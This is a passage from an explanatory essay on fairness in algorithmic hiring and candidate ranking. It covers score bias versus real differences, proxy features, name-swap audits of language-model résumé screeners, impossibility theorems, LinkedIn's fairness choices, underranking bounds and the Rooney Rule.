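A gap at the top can come from a real difference in current qualifications, from biased measurement, or from unequal noise. In these three invented cases, a cut-off that selects 10% of men gives the same ratio of 0.69:

| | Real difference | Biased measurement | Unequal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's real qualifications | 0.2 standard deviations lower on average | Same as men's | Same as men's |
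| Scores | Accurate | 0.2 too low for every woman | Best guesses, with reliability of 0.6 for women and 0.8 for men |
| Ratio when half of men pass | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Ratio when 1% of men pass | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Later performance of women and men with the same score | Equal | Women do better | Equal on average, but women's varies more |

An auditor who sees only the first page can't tell whether a gap comes from a real difference in qualifications, biased scores or noise, but each calls for a different remedy. Training or wider recruitment can reduce a real difference over time. Until then, an employer who wants a balanced page may have to accept slightly lower predicted performance. If the scores are biased, correcting them should improve both the balance of the page and the quality of the candidates on it. If the scores are noisier for one group because less is known about it,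 the employer needs better information about that group, for example from fuller profiles, work samples or interviews.

Scores from the whole pool can help identify unequal noise, because the gap it causes disappears near the middle of the list. But a real difference in spread would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, an employer could assess the same people twice, independently, and see whether the results agree less for one group.

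Telling biased scores apart from a real difference between groups requires data on outcomes. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) presents a test that needs only each person's rank, group and outcome. If a ranking puts people with better prospects first, those in one position should do at least as well on average as those in the next, whatever their groups. If women ranked directly below men do better on average than those men, swapping them would improve the list, and the scores are probably too low for women.

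The researchers tried the test on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn system that chose which members to notify about a job. Its score combined a member's chance of applying with the chance that the recruiter would pay attention to the application. They ranked the 11 highest-scoring people for each of about 193,000 jobs and compared neighbours. At all ten pairs of positions, men directly below women had better outcomes than those women, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. The system had therefore underrated men relative to women. Men also had better outcomes than women with the same score, which confirmed this. LinkedIn has since retired that version.

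The test can miss a small bias when the higher-ranked person is better by a wide enough margin to hide it. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu proved that no other test can reveal more from the same data. Margins between neighbours are smaller in longer lists, so bias is easier to detect there. When people read search results from the top, an auditor must also correct for the extra attention that high positions get.

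The outcomes also have to be trustworthy. If recruiters tend to ignore women's applications, a score that predicts recruiters' attention can pass the test while repeating their bias. Job performance would be a better measure, but employers have it only for the people they hired. To learn about the rest, they would need to interview or hire some lower-ranked candidates at random. Unlike outside auditors, LinkedIn at least knows which candidates replied to recruiters, so it could check whether its search scores predict replies equally well for women and men.

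## Why does hiding group membership leave the gap in place?

A common proposal for closing the gap is to remove names, gender and race from résumés before the software scores them. Résumés that differ only in these details then get the same score. But men and women may still reach the first page at different rates, because other parts of their résumés differ. This may explain the small advantage for men that Chen and colleagues found on résumé sites that did not use gender.

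### What a résumé reveals without a name

A proxy feature is an input that carries information about group membership without stating it. A women's college or a job title such as "waitress" can reveal gender almost by itself. A home address may suggest someone's race, and a career gap may suggest time spent raising children. Most clues are weaker, but several together can be strong evidence. Suppose 30% of candidates are women and a résumé contains five independent clues, each 1.5 times as common among women as among men. The probability that the résumé belongs to a woman rises from 30% to 76%.

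*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) measured how well software can recognise gender from such clues. The study used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, all of whom had reported their gender. Men and women often do different jobs, which would make the task too easy, so the researchers matched each man with a woman who had the same level of degree, the same field of study, similar skills and job titles, and experience within two years of his. This left 348,000 résumés.

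The researchers trained models to tell women's résumés from men's, then removed more and more information from the résumés. Each score below is the probability that a model, given one random résumé from a woman and one from a man, rates the woman's as more likely to be a woman's. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the researchers removed | Type of model | Score |
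|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Gendered words as well | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Hobbies as well | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same items | Language model | 0.82 |
| The 1,000 most revealing features as well | Language model | 0.78 |
| The top 10,000 | Language model | 0.72 |
| The top 20,000 | Language model | 0.64 |
| The top 40,000 | Language model | 0.54 |

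Switching to a stronger model more than made up for the loss of gendered words and hobbies. Words that pointed to men included "scout", "forklift" and "sergeant". Words that pointed to women included "ballet", "receptionist" and "Wellesley", the name of a women's college. Verbs also differed, with "founded" and "competed" more typical of men and "volunteered" and "organized" more typical of women.

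The scores at the bottom of the table probably make removal look more effective than it is, because the researchers deleted features from the test résumés without retraining the language model. A model trained on the stripped text might have learned to use other clues.

Parasurama and Sedoc also trained another model to predict which applicants would get a callback. Removal did not hurt its performance until the gender score had fallen to about 0.7, but further removal did. Some of the lost performance may not matter to employers, though, because a model can predict callbacks better partly by predicting recruiters' prejudices.

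A model that can work out gender will rank women lower only if the clues to gender also help it predict the outcome its developers trained it on. They may help because they are related to job performance, or because the outcome itself is biased.

### One feature, three rankings

Suppose a system scores the 200 candidates in the running example on a skills test and on their years of unbroken employment. Men and women do equally well on the test, but men average ten unbroken years and women eight, with a standard deviation of four years in each group. Among people of the same gender, those with more unbroken years do better in the job, and a difference of one standard deviation in those years matters as much for job performance as a difference of one standard deviation in test scores.

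Suppose also that only half of women's two-year shortfall affects their work. They missed some useful experience, but part of the difference comes from breaks that did no lasting harm to their skills. An accurate forecast would therefore treat a woman with eight unbroken years like a man with nine. These are the results for a first page of 25:

| What the system does with the years | Women, on average | Expected performance, in standard deviations above the pool's average | Error |
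|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 4.7 | 1.65 | Rates every woman one year too low |
| Drops them | 7.5 | 1.16 | Ignores useful differences between people of the same gender |
| Compares each person with the average for their gender | 7.5 | 1.65 | Rates every woman one year too high |
| Makes an accurate forecast | 6.0 | 1.65 | None |

The system that keeps the years doesn't use gender, and it puts the fewest women on the page. If it had each candidate's gender, it could add 1.3 women and slightly improve the page, so hiding gender causes part of the gap here.

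Dropping the years and adjusting them by gender both put 7.5 women on the page, but they select different people. Dropping the years loses about 30% of the page's advantage over a random selection. Adjusting them loses almost none of it, but requires each candidate's gender, which the law may not allow the system to use.

The most accurate approach depends on why women's records are shorter. Keeping the years would be right if the whole shortfall affected their work, and the adjustment would be right if none of it did. As with test scores, only data on later performance can show which is the case.

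### When the training target is biased

That example assumed the system could learn from real job performance. In practice, ranking models often learn from outcomes that are easier to record, such as clicks, callbacks, replies or hires. These depend on recruiters as well as candidates, so a model can predict them accurately and still be unfair.

Suppose recruiters have contacted 40% of suitable men but only 30% of equally suitable women. A model given each candidate's gender would learn to score suitable men at 0.40 and suitable women at 0.30. Without that input, the model can still lower a score according to how likely the résumé is to be a woman's. A résumé that is 80% likely to be a woman's would score 0.32, and one that is 20% likely would score 0.38. The gap between men's and women's average scores shrinks but doesn't disappear, and the penalty falls on anyone with a typically female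 résumé, including some men.

Amazon's experimental hiring software is the best-known case. As Parasurama and Sedoc recount, it did not use gender as an input, but it learned from past hiring decisions to rate men's résumés above women's. It picked up on words that men used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

A model can reproduce a gap between groups even when the data it uses only weakly predict group membership. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, used data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme that had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates. To simulate past discrimination, they relabelled a quarter of the successful women as rejected. They trained a model on the altered decisions but left gender out of its inputs. The other data, such as country and academic interests, predicted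 gender only slightly better than guessing, with a score of 0.59. The model still admitted women at only 71% of the rate for men. The researchers don't give the ratio for a model trained on the original decisions, so the altered labels may not account for the whole gap.

LinkedIn's recruiter search could have a similar problem, since its score combines a candidate's fit with their chance of replying. If women in a mostly male field receive more messages than men, they may answer a smaller fraction. If a system multiplied the two estimates, a man with a fit of 0.80 and a 30% chance of replying would score 0.24, while an equally suitable woman with a 25% chance would score 0.20. She would need a fit of 0.96 to match him.

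Nobody outside LinkedIn knows whether this happens. The effect could also go the other way, as it did in LinkedIn's InstaJobs system, which underrated men. Either kind of error can last, because a high ranking brings a candidate more contacts, and those contacts can become training examples for the next version of the model.

### Corrections that don't use gender to rank

Some correction methods use gender only during training. They change the weights on other features until men and women have similar selection rates, and the finished model ranks people without using their gender as an input. Lipton and colleagues showed that such methods can treat people of the same gender unfairly.

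One simulation included 2,000 job applicants whose past employers had hired on experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women five. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but tended to be longer among women. One method that hides group membership nearly equalised the hiring rates by giving credit for long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost their places, while several long-haired men with less experience gained places.

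A field of study can have the same effect as hair length, which an employer is unlikely to record. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how such a correction can favour applicants in human-computer interaction, which more women have chosen, over those in machine learning. A woman who specialises in machine learning would then be at a disadvantage because most people in her field are men.

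In the admissions data, the correction changed 43 applicants from accepted to rejected, five of them women. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, the most it could achieve. Separate cut-offs for men and women achieved 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%.

Separate cut-offs work better because they select the people with the highest predicted success in each group without changing the order within the group. LinkedIn's 2019 re-ranking step also kept this order. A correction that can't use gender has to move people up or down the ranking according to how typical of their gender they seem. Lipton and colleagues proved that such a correction is never more accurate than separate cut-offs that select the same numbers of men and women, and is usually less accurate.

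The proof assumes that the predictions are accurate. If past decisions were harsher on some women, such as mothers, the order among women would be wrong too, and separate cut-offs would not fix it.

### Name-swap tests of language models

Employers increasingly use language models to read and rank résumés. A name-swap test checks such a model by changing only the name, or another sign of gender or race, on a résumé and comparing the results. Recent studies have reached different conclusions about which groups the models favour, and most of the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

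In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan added names associated with Black and white men and women to real résumés. They used three language models to rank the résumés for jobs in nine occupations. In one set of results, white names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%.

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the data to measure the gaps. For one model, GritLM, they compared the selection rates of white and Black men in the first 50 places. The ratio averaged 0.763 but ranged from 0.042 to 1. It was below 0.8 in 55% of the rankings and below two-thirds in 21%.

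Chance alone often produces ratios this low, as it does with a single first page. Among 50 people drawn at random from a large pool with equal numbers of each group, the ratio would be below 0.8 about 48% of the time and below two-thirds about 12% of the time. Both figures would be lower for a small pool. Chance could explain many of the milder gaps, though probably not all the severe ones. White names had the advantage much more often, which is better evidence of bias.

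Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found the opposite tendency. They created pairs of résumés from 186 job advertisements and gave the pairs to nine models. In some pairs, one candidate had one to three more relevant qualifications than the other. In others, the two were equally qualified but differed in signs of race or gender.

When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 50% to 59%. Most models erred by choosing neither candidate rather than by choosing the weaker one.

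When two candidates were equally qualified, the models were supposed to choose neither. When résumés mentioned race or gender explicitly, for example through an award from a professional association, the models wrongly chose White men 14% of the time and candidates from the other groups 24% on average. When the models had to choose, they generally picked White men least often, although GPT-5 chose the groups at nearly equal rates. For a German-speaking sales role, the differences were smaller or reversed.

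Castleman and colleagues suggest that training intended to reduce bias may have overcorrected. But the studies also used different models and tasks. The 2024 study used models that score how closely a résumé matches a job description, while most of the newer tests used general chat models that compared two people at a time. Neither result reliably predicts how another model would treat candidates for another job.

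A third study found almost no average effect. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They created 10,800 profiles of web developers and 16 project descriptions, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score all 172,800 combinations from 0 to 10:

| Change to an ideal profile | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
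| No past projects or ratings on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female name instead of a male one | +0.002 |
| Arabic name instead of a European one | +0.001 |

Neither name effect was statistically significant, but the model weighted some details differently depending on the name. For example, it lowered the scores of men with Arabic names slightly less for inexperience but slightly more for a weak reputation. In a second test, with web content writers, female names did lower the average score.

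Names also mattered more when the model ranked three profiles together than when it scored each one separately. This would be important for candidate search if it holds up, but the evidence is preliminary. The prompt the researchers published for the ranking task is for scoring a single profile, so it is hard to tell exactly what they did.

Staff at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup have tried to automate such tests. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) ranked 100 invented candidates for each of five jobs. Each candidate had a neutral résumé and nine versions that changed combinations of details such as gender, age, language and disability. Of 90 checks, 86 passed, four needed further investigation and none failed. The average score rose by no more than 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 84% to 92% of the candidates in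 each top ten stayed there.

But the audit ranked each version separately. For instance, it compared older women with a disability only with one another. If the software had taken the same number of points from all of them, their order would not have changed. The check on average scores would have revealed such a penalty, but the audit did not measure how many women reach the top of a mixed list.

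### Why passing the test does not equalise the page

A system passes a name-swap test if

score(résumé, woman's name) = score(résumé, man's name), for every résumé

Any system that deletes names before scoring passes the test automatically. The first system in the employment example would also pass, although it puts only 4.7 women on the page. The test compares two versions of one résumé, so it doesn't measure a group's share of the page, which depends on all the résumés in the pool.

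In the Malt study, every combination of name and experience was equally common, so women were no more likely than men to lack experience. Suppose that in a real pool, 30% of women and 20% of men had too little experience. The study's 2.25-point penalty for too little experience would then lower women's average score by 0.225 points relative to men's, about 100 times the effect of a female name. If the penalty kept everyone with too little experience off the first page, the page would draw on 42 women and 112 men. It would then have 6.8 women on average instead of 7.5, even if the model ignored names.

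In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to measure both kinds of effect together. They used American population statistics to create 60,884 résumés for five occupations, so that education and experience differed between groups about as they do in reality. Four text models scored the résumés from 0 to 100, and four models that can also read images scored pictures of them.

The researchers then divided the effect of gender into three parts: one that works through education and experience, one that works through name and location, and a direct effect that none of these explain. These are two of their results, with positive numbers favouring men:

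| Effect, in points | GPT-4o-mini, software developers | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Through education and experience | +1.63 | +2.03 |
| Through name and location | −0.78 | −6.21 |
| Direct | −0.88 | +5.25 |
| Total | −0.03 | +1.08 |

For software developers, GPT-4o-mini gave men and women almost the same average score, but only because an advantage for men's qualifications cancelled out an advantage for women elsewhere. An auditor who looked only at the total score would have missed both advantages.

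Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant direct effect of gender or race in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumés had no photograph. They conclude that models can infer these characteristics even when nobody states them.

However, the direct effects are hard to interpret. If a résumé doesn't state a person's gender, gender can affect the score only through something else on the page. The researchers sorted first names into three types (male, female and neutral), so the "direct" effect may come from differences between names of the same type. For accountants, the two largest effects are nearly equal and opposite, which may mean that the method could not separate them reliably. The total effects are safer to use. Across the 20 combinations of text model and occupation, the average gap between men and women was at most 2.8 points. All four text models favoured men as accountants,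 while two clearly favoured women as construction labourers.

Photographs sometimes made a large difference. Adding a photograph raised one image model's total advantage for men applying as construction labourers from 0.1 to 7.2 points. Leaving out photographs is therefore a useful form of blinding, but it doesn't affect the part of the gap that comes from education and experience.

A system can also fail a name-swap test because its developers are trying to balance the mix of groups on the results page. For example, LinkedIn's 2019 re-ranking step would sometimes move a candidate up or down if their recorded gender changed and nothing else did.

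## Which fairness rules cannot be met together at the top of a ranking?

The three fairness rules can conflict when groups differ in scores or in how many of their members are qualified, just as a name-swap test can conflict with a balanced page.

Demographic parity and calibration can coexist, because calibration applies to the scores rather than to which candidates are shown. A platform can keep calibrated scores and select candidates from each group at the same rate by setting a different cut-off for each group, but it then treats some candidates with the same score differently.

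### What equal selection rates cost

Suppose that scores are accurate forecasts of job performance and follow a bell curve in each group, but women's average is half a standard deviation below men's. The pool has the usual 60 women and 140 men, and the system selects 20 people, or 10%. The table measures scores in standard deviations from men's average, using the proportions that a large pool would give:

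| | One cut-off for everyone | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for men | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Cut-off for women | 1.16 | 0.78 |
| Men selected | 12.2% | 10% |
| Women selected | 4.8% | 10% |
| Women among the 20, on average | 2.9 | 6 |
| Average score of selected men | 1.66 | 1.75 |
| Average score of selected women | 1.58 | 1.25 |
| Average score of all 20 | 1.646 | 1.605 |

When men and women are selected at equal rates, the last man selected has an expected performance half a standard deviation above that of the last woman. A man who scores 1.2 is rejected while a woman who scores 0.8 is selected. But the average of the whole selection falls by only 0.04, or about 2% of its advantage over a random selection.

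The average score falls so little because only about three of the 20 places go to different people. The first swap lowers the total score by almost nothing, since the highest-scoring woman below the common cut-off scores nearly the same as the lowest-scoring man above it. The loss from each further swap rises towards 0.5, and the average loss per swap is about 0.27. An employer who interviews all 20 people and hires the best would probably lose even less, because the swaps affect only the lowest-scoring people selected. A man rejected despite his higher score has more reason to complain than the employer does.

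The total drop in the average grows roughly with the square of the gap between the groups, because a wider gap means more swaps and a larger drop from each. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations would lower the average by 0.007, and a gap of 1 would lower it by 0.14.

Separate cut-offs are one of several ways to reach the same selection. Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* that for every quota, some bonus for one group selects exactly the same people. In the example, the bonus is 0.5 points for every woman.

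They tested such policies on about 3,500 applicants to an engineering degree in Chile, using earlier students' first-year grades to predict how well each applicant would do. Bonuses could remove nearly all the difference in admission rates by income or type of school with little loss in expected grades. The best policies they found gave 30 points to applicants from poorer families, 35 to those from public schools and 9.4 for gender. For comparison, the top applicant had about 833 points and the last one admitted had between 722 and 733. For income and school type, changing the weights on grades and tests without using group membership gave a worse trade-off than bonuses did.

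Zhu and Ryzhov (2022), in *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups*, study the hardest case, in which an employer fills one job. One job can't be divided between groups, so they require equal chances. If 3 of 30 candidates belong to a minority, one of those three should get the job 10% of the time.

The rule compares the best candidate from each group. It picks the minority candidate if their lead over the other candidate exceeds a threshold, which may be negative and is set so that minority candidates are picked the right percentage of the time. This works better than picking whoever ranks highest within their own group, because being in the top 5% of one group can mean a much larger advantage than being in the top 5% of another.

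They tested the rule on the records of 22,337 American law students, with final grades standing in for job performance. In each trial, it picked one of 30 students using only information from their applications:

- **Race:** Black and Hispanic students made up 6.4% of the data, but a rule that always took the highest predicted grade almost never chose them. Equal chances lowered the average grade of those chosen by about 0.05, on a scale where the two groups' averages differed by 1.08. The fair rule kept 90% of the other rule's result.
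- **Gender:** Women made up 43.8% of the students and 40% of those with the highest predicted grades in each trial. Equal chances cost almost nothing.

These records are of students, so they show that the loss can be small but not whether it is small in hiring.

Zhu and Ryzhov also prove that no rule that learns from a limited amount of past data and considers qualifications can guarantee exactly equal chances. Their proof covers only rules with no random element, so an employer could still get exactly equal chances by picking a group at random, with odds proportional to its size, and then choosing that group's best-scoring member. When a page lists many candidates, the employer can avoid the problem by fixing how many come from each group.

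### Two impossibility theorems

The best-known impossibility results grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Defenders of the software replied, also correctly, that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

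Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why. In terms of hiring, they ask for three things:

- **Calibration within groups:** among the women with a score of 0.7, 70% are qualified, and the same is true of the men and of every other score.
- **Balance for the qualified:** qualified women and qualified men have the same average score.
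- **Balance for the unqualified:** unqualified women and unqualified men have the same average score.

They prove that a scoring system can do all three only if both groups have the same share of qualified members or if the system predicts perfectly who is qualified. The theorem assumes that each person is either qualified or not, and that scores are probabilities. It applies whether the scorer is a person or a machine, and whether or not the scorer uses group membership.

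The main step of the proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to its number of qualified members. Let p be the share of the group that is qualified, y the average score of its qualified members, and x the average score of the rest. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p

If x and y are the same for two groups with different values of p, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

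In the earlier example of equal opportunity, 25 of the 60 women (42%) and 75 of the 140 men (54%) were qualified. If qualified people in both groups have an average score of 0.70, calibration requires unqualified women to average 0.21 and unqualified men 0.35. The unqualified men get higher scores on average because a larger share of the men are qualified.

A second theorem shows that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal shares of qualified people.

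Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a related result for decisions with a cut-off. It concerns predictive parity, which requires that the same fraction of those selected from each group be qualified. Call that fraction v. For any group and any way of selecting people,

unqualified people's selection rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × qualified people's selection rate

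If two groups have the same share of qualified people among those selected (v), and their qualified members are selected at the same rate, but the share of the whole group that is qualified (p) differs, then their unqualified members must be selected at different rates, unless everyone selected is qualified. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at any cut-off with predictive parity (equal v), at least one error rate had to differ between the groups.

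### The theorems on a list of 20

Yashwant and colleagues note that fairness rules for yes-or-no decisions carry over imperfectly to ranked lists. Chouldechova's formula does carry over, because it uses only the numbers of qualified and unqualified people above and below position k. It does not depend on the order within the top k, so a list can satisfy every rule discussed below and still place all the men in the top k ahead of the women.

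Here is one possible result for the first 20 places:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the pool | 60 | 140 |
| Qualified | 25 | 75 |
| Number in the first 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Qualified people among them | 4 (80%) | 12 (80%) |
| Qualified people who reach the first 20 | 16% | 16% |
| Unqualified people who reach the first 20 | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| All people who reach the first 20 | 8.3% | 10.7% |

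This list meets equal opportunity and predictive parity. As the formula requires, unqualified men are more likely to make the list than unqualified women. This difference matters less here than in a courtroom, where a false alarm can put someone in jail. An unqualified person who misses an interview probably loses little.

The conflict with demographic parity is more serious for hiring. Women are selected at 0.78 times the rate of men, just below the four-fifths threshold, and parity would require a sixth woman on the list. If she is qualified, equal opportunity fails, because 20% of qualified women would reach the list, compared with at most 16% of qualified men. If she is unqualified, predictive parity fails, because only 67% of the women listed would be qualified, compared with at least 79% of the men.

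This follows from another simple relation:

group's selection rate = p × qualified people's selection rate ÷ v

If both terms after p are the same for two groups, their selection rates are equal only if p is also the same. Even if prediction were perfect and all 20 people were qualified, equal opportunity would call for 5 women and demographic parity for 6. The two targets match only when the same share of each group is qualified, as LinkedIn assumed in 2019.

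Calibrated scores also don't guarantee predictive parity on a page, because they can fail it at a given cut-off, as Chouldechova points out. In the bell-curve example, a single cut-off gives selected women an average score of 1.58 and selected men 1.66, even though a given score means the same for both. Women's scores thin out faster above the cut-off, so a larger share of the selected women are just over it. An auditor who compared how well the selected men and women later performed could wrongly conclude that the system had favoured women.

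### Why LinkedIn came to prefer calibration

In 2019, LinkedIn re-ranked candidates to produce balanced pages. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues made predictive parity the default standard for models that allocate scarce opportunities, including recruiter search. Their formula for predictive parity is what Chouldechova calls calibration.

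They also describe the standard as giving similar scores to equally qualified candidates. Read literally, that is closer to balance for the qualified than to calibration. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, a calibrated system can give qualified women lower scores on average than qualified men.

The LinkedIn team imagine a search that returns 80 men and 20 women. If women are 20% of the people qualified for the job, they argue, showing more than 20% would mean treating candidates differently because of their gender. Whether to do so depends on the product, its users and the barriers that women face in the field, and they don't think engineers should settle that question inside a model. They therefore want the model to predict equally well for everyone, and a separate product strategy to deal with unequal outcomes. They class the 2019 re-ranking as part of that strategy.

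This clarifies who is responsible for what but doesn't remove the conflict. Someone still has to decide how many women a page should show. The team acknowledge that their choice can preserve existing inequality and even harm under-represented groups. If few members of a group have used the platform, a calibrated model may give all of them low scores, including someone highly qualified. Rastogi and Joachims's college example, in which accurate probabilities exclude every minority applicant, is an extreme case.

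One proposed remedy is to use a small portion of sessions, say 5%, to show people who might be qualified but about whom the model has little data. If some of them do well, their results become training data and their scores rise. This could improve both representation and accuracy, though the paper's figures for such a change over time are hypothetical.

Calibration can also favour women. The team found that "People Also Viewed", a feature that recommends profiles, underrated women, who made more connections than men with the same score. After testing corrections that did not use gender, the team chose one that did.

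### How far an individual can drop

Some individuals must also move down the ranking to make room when group targets are applied. *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2020) measures the worst such drop, called underranking, as the ratio of new position to old. With an underranking of 1.5, someone who was 10th can fall no lower than 15th.

Their theorem concerns a list divided into blocks of equal length, where each group has a minimum and a maximum share of every block. For some original orders, any ranking that keeps to these limits must have

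underranking ≥ 1 ÷ min(a, 1 − b)

Here a is the smallest of the groups' maximum shares, and b is the sum of their minimum shares, excluding the lowest one.

If the only rule is that women must fill at least 30% of each block, then a = 1 and b = 0.3, so the bound is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. The worst case occurs when every man originally ranks above every woman. Men can fill only 70% of each block, so n men need about n ÷ 0.7 positions.

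If each block of ten lists seven men and then three women, the first seven men keep their places. The eighth man moves to 11th, so his new rank is 1.38 times his old one. The 15th moves to 21st (1.40 times) and the 22nd to 31st (1.41 times). The ratio can therefore stay slightly below the bound in short lists, but it approaches the bound in long ones.

The bound is much higher if the platform fixes the shares at exactly 30% and 70%. In the worst case, all the women start at the top of the list, and the cap could push a woman from 30th place to 100th. A platform that wants only to prevent a shortage of women can avoid this by setting a minimum but no maximum.

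The drop is usually smaller than the worst case because groups overlap. In the bell-curve example, equal rates would move a man from about 16th place to 20th, a ratio of 1.23. Underranking also limits how much the first page can change. With an underranking of 1.43, at least 17 of the original top 25 candidates stay in the top 25.

Gorantla and colleagues designed an algorithm that reaches their bound when each group's limits are whole numbers of places per block. They tested it on credit scores for 1,000 people in Germany and reoffending scores for nearly 7,000 American defendants. The more places they required for a group that ranked low, such as women or young adults, the further the worst-affected individual fell. In some tests, an older algorithm matched theirs on group shares and on a standard measure of ranking quality but pushed individuals down much further. These results show that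 one person can suffer a large loss even when the average loss is small, though neither data set contains job candidates.

All these drops are measured from an original ranking that Gorantla and colleagues call the "true" one. They concede that a true ranking may be debatable or unavailable. If women's original scores were too low, a man who drops four places may only be moving to where he should have been.

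### When a reserved place improves the selection

In the bell-curve example, equal rates lowered the average because women's lower scores were accurate. Suppose instead that men and women perform equally well and that the scores rate every woman half a standard deviation too low. The same change of cut-offs would then raise the average performance of the 20 people by 0.036, almost as much as the earlier drop. Equal rates improve the selection once bias accounts for a little more than half of the score gap.

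Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, study the weaker measure of reserving a single place. Their example is the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002 to make teams interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. Critics worry that the rule can replace a stronger finalist with a weaker one.

In their model, a committee chooses k finalists. There are α minority applicants for every majority applicant, and the potential of both groups follows the same power law:

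P(potential ≥ t) = t^−(1 + δ)

A power law describes fields in which a few people achieve far more than the rest, such as research or music. With δ = 1, doubling the level of achievement cuts the number of people who reach it to a quarter. The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides each minority applicant's potential by a bias factor β. The reserved place changes the outcome only if all k finalists would otherwise come from the majority, in which case the best minority applicant replaces the lowest-ranked finalist.

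The simplest case has two finalists and a committee so biased that it ranks everyone in the majority above everyone in the minority. In a large pool, the reserved place then raises the finalists' expected total potential exactly when

α > (δ ÷ (1 + δ))^(1 + δ)

With δ = 1, the condition is α > 0.25, so the minority must make up more than a fifth of the pool. At a 30% pool share, α is 0.43. The second-best majority applicant has on average half the potential of the best one, while the best minority applicant has 65% of it. Replacing the second-best majority applicant with the best minority applicant therefore raises the finalists' total potential from 1.50 to 1.65, or by 10%.

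Real committees are less extreme. For limited bias, Kleinberg and Raghavan derive a longer formula, which gives these thresholds for a large pool with a 30% minority and δ = 1:

| Number of finalists | Bias factor above which a reserved place helps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.4 |

Reserving a place for a minority applicant improves a list of two finalists only if the committee severely undervalues minority applicants. If there are five finalists, it is enough for the committee to rate a minority applicant with a potential of 140 at 100. When bias is low, the reserved place does less damage to the longer list because it displaces only the fifth-best person.

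These results depend on both groups having the same distribution of potential. If the minority's potential were lower, the thresholds would rise. If the committee had no bias, any change the rule made would replace a better finalist with a worse one. The results also depend on the power law. However, Kleinberg and Raghavan show that with two finalists and equally large groups, a reserved place also helps in large pools when potential has an upper limit, however small the bias.

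A reserved place may also reduce evaluators' bias if they learn from the people they select. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) models a panel that revises its bias after each round. With n applicants and k finalists, the bias falls at a rate of roughly 1/k if one place is reserved and roughly 1/n if none is. For 200 applicants and four finalists, those rates are 1/4 and 1/200.

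An employer cannot tell from any of this which group its own scores underrate. LinkedIn's InstaJobs system underrated men, so reserving places for women could have made its error worse.

### Which conflicts could disappear?

Some of these conflicts hold for any scorer, while others depend on the scores a particular system produces:

| Conflict | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Calibration against equal average scores for both qualified and unqualified people | Equal shares of qualified people, or perfect prediction |
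| Demographic parity against equal opportunity combined with predictive parity | Equal shares of qualified people |
| Demographic parity against a single cut-off | The same fraction of each group above the cut-off |
| Demographic parity against the best expected performance | The same, with accurate scores; or enough bias against the lower-scoring group |
| Group targets against candidates' original positions | An original order that already meets the targets |

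The first two are theorems, so neither a better model nor a human recruiter can avoid them, although perfect prediction would avoid the first. But they apply to whatever outcome the employer has recorded as "qualified", and that record may be wrong. In the example, 42% of women and 54% of men were recorded as qualified. If biased assessments had overlooked seven qualified women, the true shares would be 53% and 54%, and the conflict would almost disappear.

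The other three depend on how far apart the groups' scores are, and the loss they cause shrinks quickly as the gap narrows. A gap of 0.06 standard deviations is enough to explain the excess shortage of women on the first page in the LinkedIn audit. With that gap, under the bell-curve assumptions used here, choosing men and women at equal rates would lower the average expected performance of those selected by less than 0.001 standard deviations.

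## What do the law and missing group data prevent?

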